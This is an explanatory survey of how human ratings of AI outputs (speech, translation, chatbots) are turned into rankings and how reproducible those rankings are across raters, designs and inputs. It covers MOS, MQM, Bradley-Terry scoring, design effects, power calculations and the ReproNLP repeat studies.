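# Reproducibility of Human Preference Evaluations Across Rater Pools, Interfaces and Time

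## How human judgements become a ranking, and what counts as reproducing it

A human preference evaluation ranks AI systems by asking people to judge their outputs. Researchers and developers rely on it where an output has no single right answer, as with a translation, a synthetic voice, a picture or a chatbot's reply. *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2023) reports a test in which crowd workers rated identical sets of clips from two speech synthesisers on a five-point scale. Among workers with good approval records, FastSpeech2 scored slightly higher than Tacotron2, by 3.70 to 3.61. Among 29 workers who had also passed a short listening test, the order reversed, and Tacotron2 led by 3.51 to 3.17.

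### From outputs to a ranking

An evaluation begins with a choice of systems and of inputs to give them. Chiang, Huang and Lee had three synthesisers speak the same 50 sentences and added a human recording of each, treated as a fourth system, which made 200 clips. Each clip is an item, the unit that a rater judges, and the systems that appear together form the comparison set. Organisers have a lot of freedom in choosing systems and inputs. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main public contest among translation systems every year. For the 2025 round, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the organisers evaluated 60 systems, 24 of which they had added themselves, and developed a sampling technique to find source texts that were hard to translate.

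The organisers then recruit raters. Depending on the study, these may be crowd workers from platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, professional translators, or students from the laboratory's own university. The organisers may also screen candidates by nationality, first language, past approval rate or a qualifying test. The people selected form the rater pool.

The raters then see the outputs on a page. The organisers decide how the question is worded, how the scale is labelled, whether the page shows one output or several, and whether a sentence appears alone or inside its document. They also decide who judges what. In the speech study, nine raters heard each clip, and no questionnaire contained the same sentence twice. After collecting the ratings, most organisers discard some of them. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that quality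 checks at WMT in 2020 removed so many that the English–German test set had only 0.47 ratings per text segment left.

Aggregation turns the remaining judgements into one number per system. The simplest method is to average them. WMT has also standardised each rater's scores first, by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, so that harsh and lenient raters carry equal weight. This choice can change which system wins. In the 2020 Chinese–English results that Freitag and colleagues list, VolcTrans ranks first on standardised scores and fifth on raw ones, while DeepMind's system ranks sixth on standardised scores and first on raw ones, although both rankings use the same ratings from the same people. Standardising is not always the safer choice, because if a rater happened to receive mostly weak systems, subtracting that rater's mean hides the weakness.

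The last step is a significance test, which checks whether the gap between two systems is larger than chance in the sampling of ratings would produce. The right test depends on how the raters answered. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for reviewers of speech papers, recommends rank-based tests (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test or the Mann–Whitney test) for scores on a scale. Such scores are ordinal, meaning that the step from "fair" to "good" need not equal the step from "good" to "excellent". For choices between two outputs, a binomial test is enough. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of those pairs would look different even if all ten systems were equally good. Corrections such as Bonferroni's reduce the risk of these false positives but make it more likely that real differences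 are missed. The guidelines also warn against reading "no significant difference" as "equivalent", since a small or careless evaluation will detect almost no differences.

### The four main instruments

The **mean opinion score** (MOS) comes from telephone engineering. A rater hears one clip and scores it from 1 to 5, and the system's MOS is the average. Chiang, Huang and Lee asked raters "How natural (i.e. human-sounding) is this recording", with labels running from "Bad" to "Excellent". In the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running contest, teams build synthetic voices from the same recordings and one set of listeners judges them all. Other speech researchers copy its MOS protocol for naturalness. Cooper and colleagues ask authors to cite that protocol if they test naturalness and the telephone standard, ITU-T P.800, if they test quality. Image researchers use similar scales for realism or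 for how well a picture matches its prompt.

MOS is cheap and easy to explain. However, *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible evaluation of text-to-speech, points out that scores bunch together at the top of the scale once all the systems are good, which hides the remaining differences. A MOS also has no fixed meaning outside its own test, so Cooper and colleagues tell authors to include rival systems in their own listening test instead of copying the rivals' published scores.

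**MUSHRA.** In a MUSHRA test, the rater gets several versions of the same clip on one page and scores them together, usually from 0 to 100. One version is a hidden copy of the reference recording, and at least one is an anchor, which the organisers have deliberately degraded. The reference and the anchor set the two ends of the scale. Audio engineers designed the method for compressed sound, where they know how to make a recording worse by a known amount. There is no agreed way to make bad synthetic speech, so Cooper and colleagues hold that a true MUSHRA test for synthesis does not exist. They call such tests "MUSHRA-like", and the scores are as relative as a MOS.

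**Error marking.** In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained rater, usually a professional translator, highlights each error in a translation and gives it a category and a severity. The rater gives no overall score, which is instead calculated from the marked errors. In the version that Freitag and colleagues built, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor awkward phrases therefore scores 7, and lower is better. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing between systems.

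MQM is slow and expensive, which is one reason WMT does not use it everywhere. WMT has changed its evaluation method several times. It began in 2006 with five-point scores for adequacy and fluency, ranked outputs against each other from 2008 to 2016, then moved to a continuous scale from 0 to 100. In 2025, professional raters used MQM for two language pairs and Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the rest. ESA is a cheaper hybrid in which the rater marks the errors and then gives a score. WMT (2025) defines the ESA score as "a direct assessment primed by the act of annotating precise error spans". For its next round, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive version of the human evaluation. Any comparison of translation systems across these years is also a comparison of evaluation methods.

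In a **pairwise choice**, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. Speech researchers call this an AB test. Image studies use it heavily, since most people find it easier to choose between two pictures than to give one a score. It is also the basis of arenas, public websites where visitors type any request, read the answers of two anonymous systems side by side, and vote before the site reveals the systems' names. The best known, now called Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to hold a large and changing crowd to one grading standard. Voters could also declare a tie or call both answers bad. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

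### From choices to points

Pairwise votes have to be converted into scores before systems can be ranked. The most obvious score, each system's share of wins, is misleading. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, notes that a raw win rate ignores the strength of the opponents. A mediocre system that meets only weak opponents will look excellent.

The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. The model gives each system a single strength, u, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

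P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

Software then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Two systems that were never compared directly can still be ranked against each other if a chain of shared opponents links them. The formula uses only differences between strengths, so adding the same constant to every strength leaves the predicted vote probabilities unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a system's Bradley-Terry score has meaning only relative to the scores of other systems.

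Leaderboards usually print these strengths on a scale that looks like chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A wins a share p of its contests with B, then

A's lead in points = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

If raters prefer A in 52.5% of cases, the odds are 0.525 / 0.475, or 1.105. The base-10 logarithm of the odds is 0.0435, and multiplying that by 400 gives A a lead of about 17 points. (With natural logarithms, as in the first formula, the multiplier is about 174.) Arena's statisticians also add 1000 to every score. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the whole conversion "purely cosmetic". Chatbot Arena first used the Elo method from chess, which updates ratings after each game, but the team switched to Bradley-Terry because its estimates are statistically better behaved.

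Rating gaps can also be converted back into win rates. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings digest from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reported that Claude Fable 5 (1507 ± 5 points) and Claude Opus 4.6 (1505 ± 4) led Arena's text leaderboard in the first week of September 2026. A two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of contests. All of the top ten scored at least 1492, so the rating model predicts that the leader would beat even the tenth system only about 52% of the time.

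Arena therefore prints a range beside each rank. The best rank a system could hold is one plus the number of systems whose confidence intervals lie wholly above its own. Arena computes the worst rank similarly and treats two systems as tied if their rank ranges overlap. The confidence intervals account for chance variation in which votes were sampled, but not for how the results would change if a different group of people voted.

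Bradley-Terry also assumes that preferences follow a single order, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. The model fits the 45 pairwise win rates among ten systems with only nine free parameters. If one group of voters prefers brevity and another prefers detail, the fitted scores average over a disagreement that no single ranking can represent.

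### What a single rating contains

It helps to write one rater's score for one item as a sum:

score = system quality + rater leniency + item difficulty + interactions + effect of the test's context + noise

Leniency is a rater's habit of scoring everything high or low. Item difficulty is how hard the input is, whichever system handles it. A dense legal text, for example, will lower every translation's score. The interactions are departures from these general tendencies. A rater may especially like one system's style, a system may be unusually good or bad at certain inputs, and a rater who knows a subject may score everything about it more harshly. Context is whatever all the raters in one test share, such as the instructions, the interface, the date and the other systems present. It can widen or narrow the range of scores. Noise is what would differ if the same person judged the same item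 again.

Now let one rater judge systems A and B on the same input, in the same test, and subtract:

score(A) − score(B) = difference in quality + difference in taste and fit + any context effect that favours one system + noise

Subtracting one of a rater's scores from the other on the same item cancels the rater's leniency, the item's difficulty and the rater's particular severity about that subject, because each affects both scores equally. In a pairwise vote, the rater makes this comparison before anything is recorded, so an arena doesn't need a common grading standard.

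Whether differences in rater severity cancel out depends on the design, though, and those differences can be large. The six professionals who marked English–German errors for Freitag and colleagues gave averages ranging from 1.69 to 2.45 penalty points per segment, although all had received roughly the same amount of work from each system. Two neighbouring systems, OPPO and eTranslation, differed by 0.08. Had the severest rater judged one and the mildest the other, the gap between the raters would have been more than nine times the gap between the systems. The team found that comparisons become more accurate if every system is judged on the same sentences, and more accurate still if the same raters do the judging.

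Neither careful design nor more votes from the same rater pool can remove taste and fit from the difference. Averaging over many raters and inputs shrinks the accidental part, but the result converges on the average taste of that pool and the average fit to that set of inputs. A different pool or set has different averages.

The translation data show how the fit term works. The machine systems mostly struggled with the same documents, so difficulty largely cancels out when they are compared with each other. Human translators of the English–German texts stayed at about one penalty point across documents. The machines came close to them on easy documents but fell well behind on hard ones. The measured gap between human and machine therefore depends on which documents the organisers picked.

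Context can shift all scores equally or affect some systems more than others. If the rating page makes all raters slightly more generous, scores rise together, which preserves the differences within the test but prevents comparison with last year's scores. If the instructions draw attention to background hiss, a system that hisses scores lower relative to the others, and the ranking can change.

### What a second study can reproduce

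In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same team repeats a study under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when the team, the rater pool, the interface or the date differs. Machine learning researchers use the words less strictly, and some swap them. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) uses "reproduction" to mean another laboratory copying the original experiment as exactly as it can. The older distinction suits rankings better, because a highly repeatable study can still produce a different ranking when other people do the rating.

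Judging a reproduction also requires deciding what should agree with the original. Belz and Thomson sort results by their form (single scores, sets of scores, labels attached to pieces of text, and stated findings) and assign a measure to each form. For a ranking of systems, four levels of agreement matter. In the table, the original study gave systems A, B and C scores of 4.2, 4.0 and 3.5.

| Level | What must agree | A second study that succeeds here | Usual measure |
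|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | The numbers themselves | 4.2, 4.0, 3.5 | Coefficient of variation |
| Size of differences | The gaps between systems | 3.7, 3.5, 3.0 | Gaps side by side; Pearson's correlation |
| Rank order | Who is above whom | 3.9, 3.8, 2.4 | Spearman's rho; Kendall's tau |
| Significant differences | Which pairs the test separates, and in which direction | Depends on the number and spread of ratings | Findings confirmed or not |

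The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the repeated scores as a percentage of their mean. Belz and Thomson correct it for small samples. Pearson's correlation is a looser check on differences than it appears, since it is still 1 if every gap between scores doubles in the repeat evaluation.

The terms of the sum explain why a result can be reproduced at one level but not at another. A stricter rater pool lowers all the scores but may leave the gaps between them unchanged. A compressed scale narrows the gaps but keeps the order. A pool with different preferences can change the order.

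Significance should be considered separately because it depends on the size of the study as well as on the systems. A repeat with a third of the ratings may find exactly the same gap without it being statistically significant. The repeat is a weaker study but does not contradict the original. The two would contradict each other if both found significant gaps in opposite directions.

Most comparisons of whole rankings use a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Kendall's tau is the number of system pairs that both studies put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is computed from the difference d between each system's two ranks. For n systems without ties, rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)). Neither is very informative when there are few systems. Three systems have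 only six possible orders, so two studies that ranked them at random would agree perfectly one time in six.

The range of quality matters even more. Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers score ten sets of Chinese–English translations from 0 to 6, while professionals marked errors in the same ten. The two rankings agree on 27 of the 45 pairs and disagree on 18, which gives a tau of 0.20 and a rho of 0.32. Both groups put the same two systems at the bottom. Without those two, the rankings agree on only 10 of the remaining 28 pairs, and tau falls to −0.29. Tau is positive for the full set only because the rankings agree on all 17 of the easy pairs that include a weak system.

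If two studies both rank five clearly good systems above five clearly bad ones, but order the systems within each group independently at random, they will agree on all 25 pairs of one good and one bad system and on about half of the other 20 pairs. Kendall's tau will then average 0.56, even though neither ranking gives any information about which of the good systems is best.

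## How much a ranking changes when only the sample of raters and items changes

If a team repeats an evaluation with the same systems, rating page and recruitment, the scores will still shift because different people will take part and the team may draw different inputs. Every later comparison depends on the size of this shift. If two rater pools give results 0.1 points apart, the gap is evidence of a difference between the pools only if two samples from the same pool would usually differ by less than that. Researchers normally estimate this variation from a single study using the standard error, but the usual calculation gives too small a value for human ratings.

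### What 1,000 ratings are worth

The standard error is the typical distance between a study's average score and the average that an unlimited number of ratings would give. For n independent ratings with standard deviation σ, it is σ/√n. But most raters judge many items, and one person's ratings resemble each other, so they are not independent. If a harsh rater scores 20 clips, the team gets 20 low scores but has sampled only one person's harshness.

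Statisticians express this resemblance as the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between raters. When a rater gives m ratings, the variance of that rater's average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

Averaging shrinks the variation among the rater's own scores but leaves the rater's leniency untouched. With independent ratings the variance would be σ²/m. Dividing the actual variance by this figure gives the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance:

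design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 50 raters give 20 ratings each and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 ratings are equivalent to 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208, independent ones. The real standard error is 2.2 times the one from the ordinary formula. More ratings from the same raters add little, since even 100 each, or 5,000 in total, would be equivalent to only about 240 independent ratings, and that number can't exceed 250 however many more they give. Spreading the original 1,000 ratings over 100 raters would make them equivalent to about 357.

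This calculation applies to one system's score. When the same raters judge both A and B, their leniency cancels out of the comparison, but each rater's preferences remain somewhat correlated across sentences, because a rater who prefers A's voice on one sentence will tend to prefer it on the next.

### 113 listening tests, run twice

In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) measured the problem directly by rerunning 113 of Google's speech tests. Crowd workers did the original tests between September 2021 and September 2022, and the repeats in October and November 2022. The questions, scales and clips stayed the same. Each test had about 1,000 clips, with one rating per clip. MOS raters scored naturalness from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. AB raters said which of two clips sounded better, and by how much, on a scale from −3 to +3.

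If a test has standard error s, two runs of it should differ by 2s/√π on average, which is about 1.13 times s. The team compared this expectation with the differences that they observed:

| Average difference between the two runs | MOS tests | AB tests |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Expected from ordinary standard errors | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Expected from clustered standard errors (bootstrap) | 0.069 | 0.045 |
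| Expected from clustered standard errors (design effect) | 0.068 | 0.046 |

A clustered standard error treats all of one rater's scores as a block. One way to compute it is to divide the sample size by the design effect before applying the usual standard error formula. The other is to use a bootstrap that draws raters at random, with replacement, and includes all of each drawn rater's scores. This is repeated thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the resulting averages is the standard error. An ordinary bootstrap draws individual ratings, so it doesn't account for the dependence among scores from the same rater.

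For MOS, the repeated scores varied almost three times as much as the ordinary formula predicts, while the clustered estimates matched that variation almost exactly. This corresponds to a design effect of about eight, so 1,000 ratings carried about as much information as 120 independent ones. Camp and colleagues also tested whether resampling in big blocks had itself caused the larger errors. When they kept the blocks the same size but filled them with ratings from random people, the estimates fell back to the ordinary level, which showed that block size was not the cause.

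Scores changed by only 0.015 ± 0.021 overall, so time does not explain the differences. The inputs do not explain them either, because the repeats reused the same clips. A team that also drew new sentences should expect larger differences.

Clustering estimates the average size of the error correctly but predicts the error in any single test poorly. Across the MOS tests, the rank correlation between the clustered standard error and the change that followed was 0.38 ± 0.20, compared with 0.06 ± 0.23 for ordinary bootstrapping. For AB tests, clustering did not clearly improve this correlation.

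In the same data, comparing two systems with a direct AB test was more reproducible than running a separate MOS test for each and subtracting the scores. The team used 40 comparisons that had both kinds of result, chosen so that neither method started with an advantage. The Pearson correlation between original and repeat was 0.975 ± 0.02 for AB tests and 0.835 ± 0.10 for MOS differences. The rank correlations were 0.81 ± 0.11 and 0.60 ± 0.21. Because the rank correlation intervals overlap, the AB test's advantage is clearer for the size of the differences than for their order.

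Single MOS scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.956, were much more repeatable than the differences between them. The 40 comparisons mostly involved systems of similar quality, so the true differences were close to zero and much of the measured difference was noise. Subtracting the score of a randomly chosen system instead raised the correlation for differences to 0.945. A wide range of quality makes a method look reliable on this measure, just as it inflates Kendall's tau.

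The result may not hold for all MOS tests, because each of Google's contained a single system. Different raters could therefore score A and B, and differences in their leniency did not cancel out. If the same people had scored both systems in one test, the difference between the systems' scores might well have been steadier. Camp and colleagues left such designs to later work. They found that AB results depended less on the number of raters, which makes AB tests safer for a team that can recruit only a few.

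### Which designs give the same ranking twice

A ranking of 15 translation systems involves 105 pairwise comparisons, compared with one in a speech test of two systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied how the allocation of work to raters affects a whole ranking. For the study, professional translators used MQM to mark errors in the English–German and English–Chinese outputs from WMT's 2022 contest. The data cover 181 source documents, with 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three raters, from pools of seven and six people, judged every output, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of text segments.

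Stable ranking probability is calculated over a set of studies that share a design. For two studies X and Y in the set, Y confirms X if every pair of systems that differs significantly in X differs in the same direction in Y, even if the difference is not significant in Y. The stable ranking probability is the share of ordered pairs (X, Y) in which Y confirms X.

Y fails to confirm X if it reverses even one result. If X separates 60 pairs of systems and each result independently has a 99% chance of holding up, Y confirms X only 55% of the time. The team chose this strict criterion because easy pairs dominated Kendall's tau, which therefore varied little between designs. However, if X finds no significant differences, any Y confirms it, so a design can score well by detecting very little.

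To compare designs, the researchers simulated studies from the real ratings:

1. They drew a set of documents.
2. For each document, they assigned the systems' translations to raters who had in fact judged them, following the rules of the design.
3. They took those raters' actual scores, averaged them for each system, and tested every pair of systems. The test kept segments from one document together, since they too are not independent.
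4. They repeated this 250 times per design and sample size, drawing new documents after every 50 studies, and compared only studies that used the same documents.

Since the documents stay fixed within each comparison, the instability comes from who rated what.

The largest gain in ranking stability came from giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater. Riley's team call this pseudo-side-by-side because the rater still sees one translation at a time. For English–German, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with unrestricted assignment. An intermediate design, which gave each rater equally many outputs from every system but from different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. It removes only the effect of a rater's general leniency, while using the same document for every system also removes the effects of the document's difficulty and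 subject.

Many crowdsourcing platforms let fast raters do as much work as they like, which can divide the work very unequally. In the simulations, equal shares of work produced more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal shares produced more stable rankings for English–Chinese.

The researchers attribute this to how the raters disagreed. When two English–Chinese raters judged the same documents, their overall rankings of the systems matched closely, with an average tau of 0.85, but on single documents tau was only 0.29. The English–German figures were 0.69 and 0.40. If any English–Chinese rater would reach much the same overall ranking, letting one person judge a large block of documents does little harm, whereas dividing the block adds noise because raters are matched to documents by chance.

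That is plausible, but the simulation may also have favoured unequal shares. The English–Chinese data consist of two halves with three raters each. In the most unequal case, one person judges each half, so only nine assignments are possible and about one in nine pairs of simulated studies would have identical ratings. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares together with clear guidelines and training. With one result for equal shares and one against, that part of their advice rests more on avoiding dependence on a single rater's taste than on experimental evidence.

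The team also tried standardising each rater's scores with the z-score method that WMT has used. This gave the most stable rankings of the four options tested, but the gain was often small when work was balanced and one rater judged all systems' versions of a document. The gain was much larger when the assignment was unbalanced or unrestricted, and for English–Chinese it could make up for not grouping the versions this way. So z-scores mostly correct a problem that a better assignment would have prevented. Under unrestricted assignment, they can also penalise a system because of which other systems its raters judged. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) showed in simulations that unusually good or bad systems can alter the ranking of the others.

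With a fixed budget, a team can collect one rating for each output of n documents or two ratings for each output of n/2 documents. Collecting single ratings on more documents was consistently more stable. The researchers drew new documents for every simulated study in this test because two double-rated studies would otherwise have shared more of their ratings by chance.

These results come from expert raters, two language pairs and at most seven people per pool. The absolute level of stability is probably also too high, because the simulated studies choose from only three ratings per output. Two simulated studies of the same documents therefore share about a third of their ratings, whereas a real repeat would collect new ones.

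Riley and colleagues also warn that a more stable ranking can be further from the true one. In the extreme case, if the same person did all the rating every time, the rankings might repeat almost perfectly but would reflect that person's taste. Stable ranking probability can't detect this bias because it compares studies only with each other.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

A much-cited rule that speech tests need at least 30 raters and 150 judgements per system comes from *Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015). The researchers reanalysed the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, in which 194 people scored the naturalness of ten synthetic voices and natural speech, most of them scoring each voice five times. They drew smaller groups of raters 1,000 times and compared each group's ranking with the full one. With 30 paid raters in soundproof booths, Kendall's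 tau averaged more than 0.98. Most of the remaining disagreement came from two pairs of neighbouring systems that kept changing places.

Many researchers used far fewer raters. Of the 46 MOS and preference tests that the team counted at Interspeech 2014, 28 had at most 20 raters, including 18 that had at most ten.

The threshold is easy to apply too broadly. Each small group was part of the full data, which raises the correlation, and the voices ranged widely in quality. Online volunteers, who used their own equipment, separated fewer systems than the same number of paid raters. Wester and colleagues therefore advise "significantly more data and listeners" for crowdsourced tests, and say that systems that differ only slightly may need a lot more data.

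How much more depends on the size of the difference. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analysed 4,004 comparisons of two translation systems from Microsoft's internal tests. Raters had scored translations from 0 to 100, giving about 1,200 judgements per comparison. The relevant quantity is statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. The team simulated how many judgements it takes to reach 95% power at the 5% significance level. For English–French, the totals across both systems were:

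| True difference between systems (points out of 100) | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12,498 |
| 1.0 | 3,434 |
| 1.5 | 1,560 |
| 2.0 | 856 |
| 3.0 | 404 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds. In Microsoft's actual English–French tests, only differences above 3.8 points were significant at least 95% of the time. The median observed difference was 1.2 points, so most differences were too small to detect reliably.

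Pairwise votes follow the same law. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for 90% power at the 5% level:

votes needed ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between a system's true share of wins and one half. Establishing that a system leads takes about 263 votes if it wins 60% of its contests, and about 4,200 if it wins 52.5%. When two systems are that close, a few votes can decide which ranks higher in an arena. These counts are a best case because the rule leaves out ties and treats all votes as independent. If the same people vote repeatedly, the required number of votes rises by a factor equal to the design effect.

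Small margins are common in real data. Lee found that 17.6% of chatbot pairs with at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena had a margin of 10 percentage points or less. The same was true of 14.2% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between generated images, and of 41% in BigCodeArena, where voters compare computer programs and can run them.

Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. A pilot of that size will identify very large differences but is too crude for planning a close contest. In Lee's example, a system wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that about 731 votes are needed. But a share based on 50 votes has a standard error of seven percentage points. The true share could easily be 50%, in which case no number of votes would be enough, or 65%, in which case about 117 would do.

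Some teams try to save money by testing for significance as the ratings arrive and stopping at the first significant result. Each extra test is another chance of a false positive, so the real error rate rises above 5%. Wei and colleagues simulated a legitimate version, in which the team plans three tests in advance, requires a p-value below 0.0221 at each, and also stops if the p-value is above 0.5. It needed an average of 990 judgements to match the power of a fixed test with 1,200. Most of the saving comes from abandoning small differences early, so the method suits developers who don't care about them, but is less suitable for ordering the top of a leaderboard.

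### Which inputs get judged

The choice of inputs can change a ranking even if the raters are perfectly consistent. WMT, a machine translation contest, can rarely afford to have people judge the whole test set, and in some years raters covered as little as 12.5% of it for some language pairs. To isolate the effect of this sampling, Lo and Knowles (2023), in *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation*, replaced the raters with automatic metrics, which are programs that compare a translation with a human one. They scored every translation from the 2019–2022 contests and checked whether the part sampled for human judgment gave the same ranking as the full set.

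When WMT sampled whole documents separately for each system, at least two systems changed places in 34 of 43 contests, according to the YiSi-1 metric. Separate sampling can give one system easier documents than another. Lo and Knowles proposed judging every system on the same inputs and taking from each document a passage proportional to the document's length. In the median simulation, rankings changed in only 18 of the 43 contests.

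Their comparison changed both the inputs, which became shared, and the passages, which became shorter, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. In 2022 WMT had already used shared inputs for 12 language pairs, with passages of up to ten segments. There the ranking changed for 8 of the 12 pairs with or without the new method. The count also includes swaps between nearly identical systems, so it is a poor guide to how serious the changes were.

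WMT's ten-segment limit also reduced the weight of long documents in the test. In the Ukrainian–Czech data, documents of 50 segments or more made up 19% of the full test set but only 4% of the sample, so a system that was unusually good at long texts would have got little credit for it.

Better sampling can also reduce the error that comes from rating only part of a test set. In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) tried to predict a rater's average MQM score for a system on a whole test set from the rater's marks on 5% to 50% of it. They spread the sample evenly over documents and used automatic metrics to correct for samples that happened to be easy or hard. The average error fell from 0.290 to 0.224 penalty points for Chinese–English and from 0.171 to 0.147 for English–German. The English–German error is still almost twice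 the 0.08-point gap between OPPO and eTranslation in the same WMT data, though part of it would cancel if the rater marked the same segments for both systems.

Statistical corrections of this kind can help only a little. In crowd ratings from WMT's 2021 contest, Wei and colleagues attributed 23% of the variance to real differences in quality between translations and the rest to the raters. Even a perfect automatic metric could remove only that 23%, which would give the same precision as a budget 1.3 times as large.

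### More items or more raters per item

If most of the noise comes from raters, it seems natural to ask several people about each output. For a system's average score this is usually the wrong conclusion. Suppose a team collects K independent ratings for each of N inputs. Then

variance of the average = input variance / N + rater noise / (N × K)

Under a fixed budget, the total number of ratings, N × K, stays the same, and so does the term for rater noise. Raising K, the number of ratings per input, only reduces N, the number of inputs, which makes the term for inputs larger. One rating per input is therefore best, as Riley and colleagues found, provided that new inputs are available and cheap. Once a team has used all its inputs, it can reduce the noise further only by collecting more ratings on them.

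Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures, and that up to 100 can be worthwhile. But they studied a different task. Their models predict how people will rate something, such as the toxicity of a social media comment, and the evaluation measures which model comes closer to the human ratings. The researchers simulated a human crowd, a model A with the same distribution of answers, and a slightly distorted model B, then checked how often a test detected that A was better.

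One measure Homan and colleagues use is the absolute error, the distance between the model's average answer and the crowd's average answer for each comment. Even the perfect model A has some error, because two averages of K answers from the same distribution differ by 2σ/√(πK) on average if the distribution is roughly normal. With σ at one scale point, that is 0.50 points when K is 5 and 0.11 when K is 100. These distances are all positive, so averaging over more comments doesn't cancel them, and they can hide a small distortion in model B. Only more ratings per comment reduce them. With 1,000 comments, each comment needed at least 25 ratings before the absolute error separated the models.

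Another measure counts the comments on which A comes closer than B. Small changes in the averages rarely alter which one is closer, and for this measure more comments with fewer ratings each worked better. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that the best balance between items and ratings per item also depended on the measure when raters chose between categories. In every dataset, the smallest adequate budget for at least one measure was 1,000 ratings or fewer, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. Measures that use the full spread of answers gained most from extra raters.

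More raters per item are therefore worth paying for when the result depends on how opinions of each item are divided, as when a team wants to know what share of people find each chatbot reply offensive. If the team only wants to know which of two translation systems is better on average, it should spend the money on more documents.

Both of these simulation studies treated ratings of different items as independent, as though no rater had judged more than one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. In its toxicity data, a single small group of raters had judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept those groups together, the number of ratings needed for a significant result doubled for some measures and rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy.

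## What happened when other laboratories repeated published evaluations

A laboratory that repeats someone else's evaluation depends on what the original researchers published or kept, whereas Google already had the clips, rating page and instructions when it reran its own speech tests. ReproHum, a UK-funded project with more than 20 partner laboratories, investigated what makes such repeats succeed in natural language processing (NLP), mostly for systems that write, summarise or rephrase text. It released many of its results through shared tasks, in which teams repeat published evaluations and report how closely their results match the originals. Anya Belz of Dublin City University and several colleagues ran these tasks as ReproGen in 2021 and 2022, and as ReproNLP from 2023 to 2025.

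### How many evaluations could be repeated at all

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe how they looked for evaluations to repeat. They searched papers published from 2018 to 2022 in a leading conference (ACL) and journal (TACL) for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They excluded papers without a new evaluation of system outputs, studies that followed raters over a long period, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, and any that would have cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments. They then wrote to the remaining papers' authors.

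| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable | 116 |
| Author replied | 45 |
| Author supplied enough to start work | 20 |
| All required details clear | 15 |

Only 39% of authors answered, and 13% of the suitable papers remained at the end of the process. Fewer than 5% could have been repeated from public information alone. For 59 of the 116 papers, the team couldn't tell how many raters took part, and for 37 it couldn't tell what kind of people the raters were. Authors who replied often had nothing to send, most commonly because they had left the position, usually a graduate studentship, and the files were gone.

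The group checked the 5% figure in Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, using 20 randomly chosen papers and only public sources. They found both the rated outputs and the rating page for one paper. This fits the larger sample, though with only 20 papers the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to a quarter. Of the 26 experiments in these papers, the number of raters was clear for 14, and whether the raters had a practice task was clear for two.

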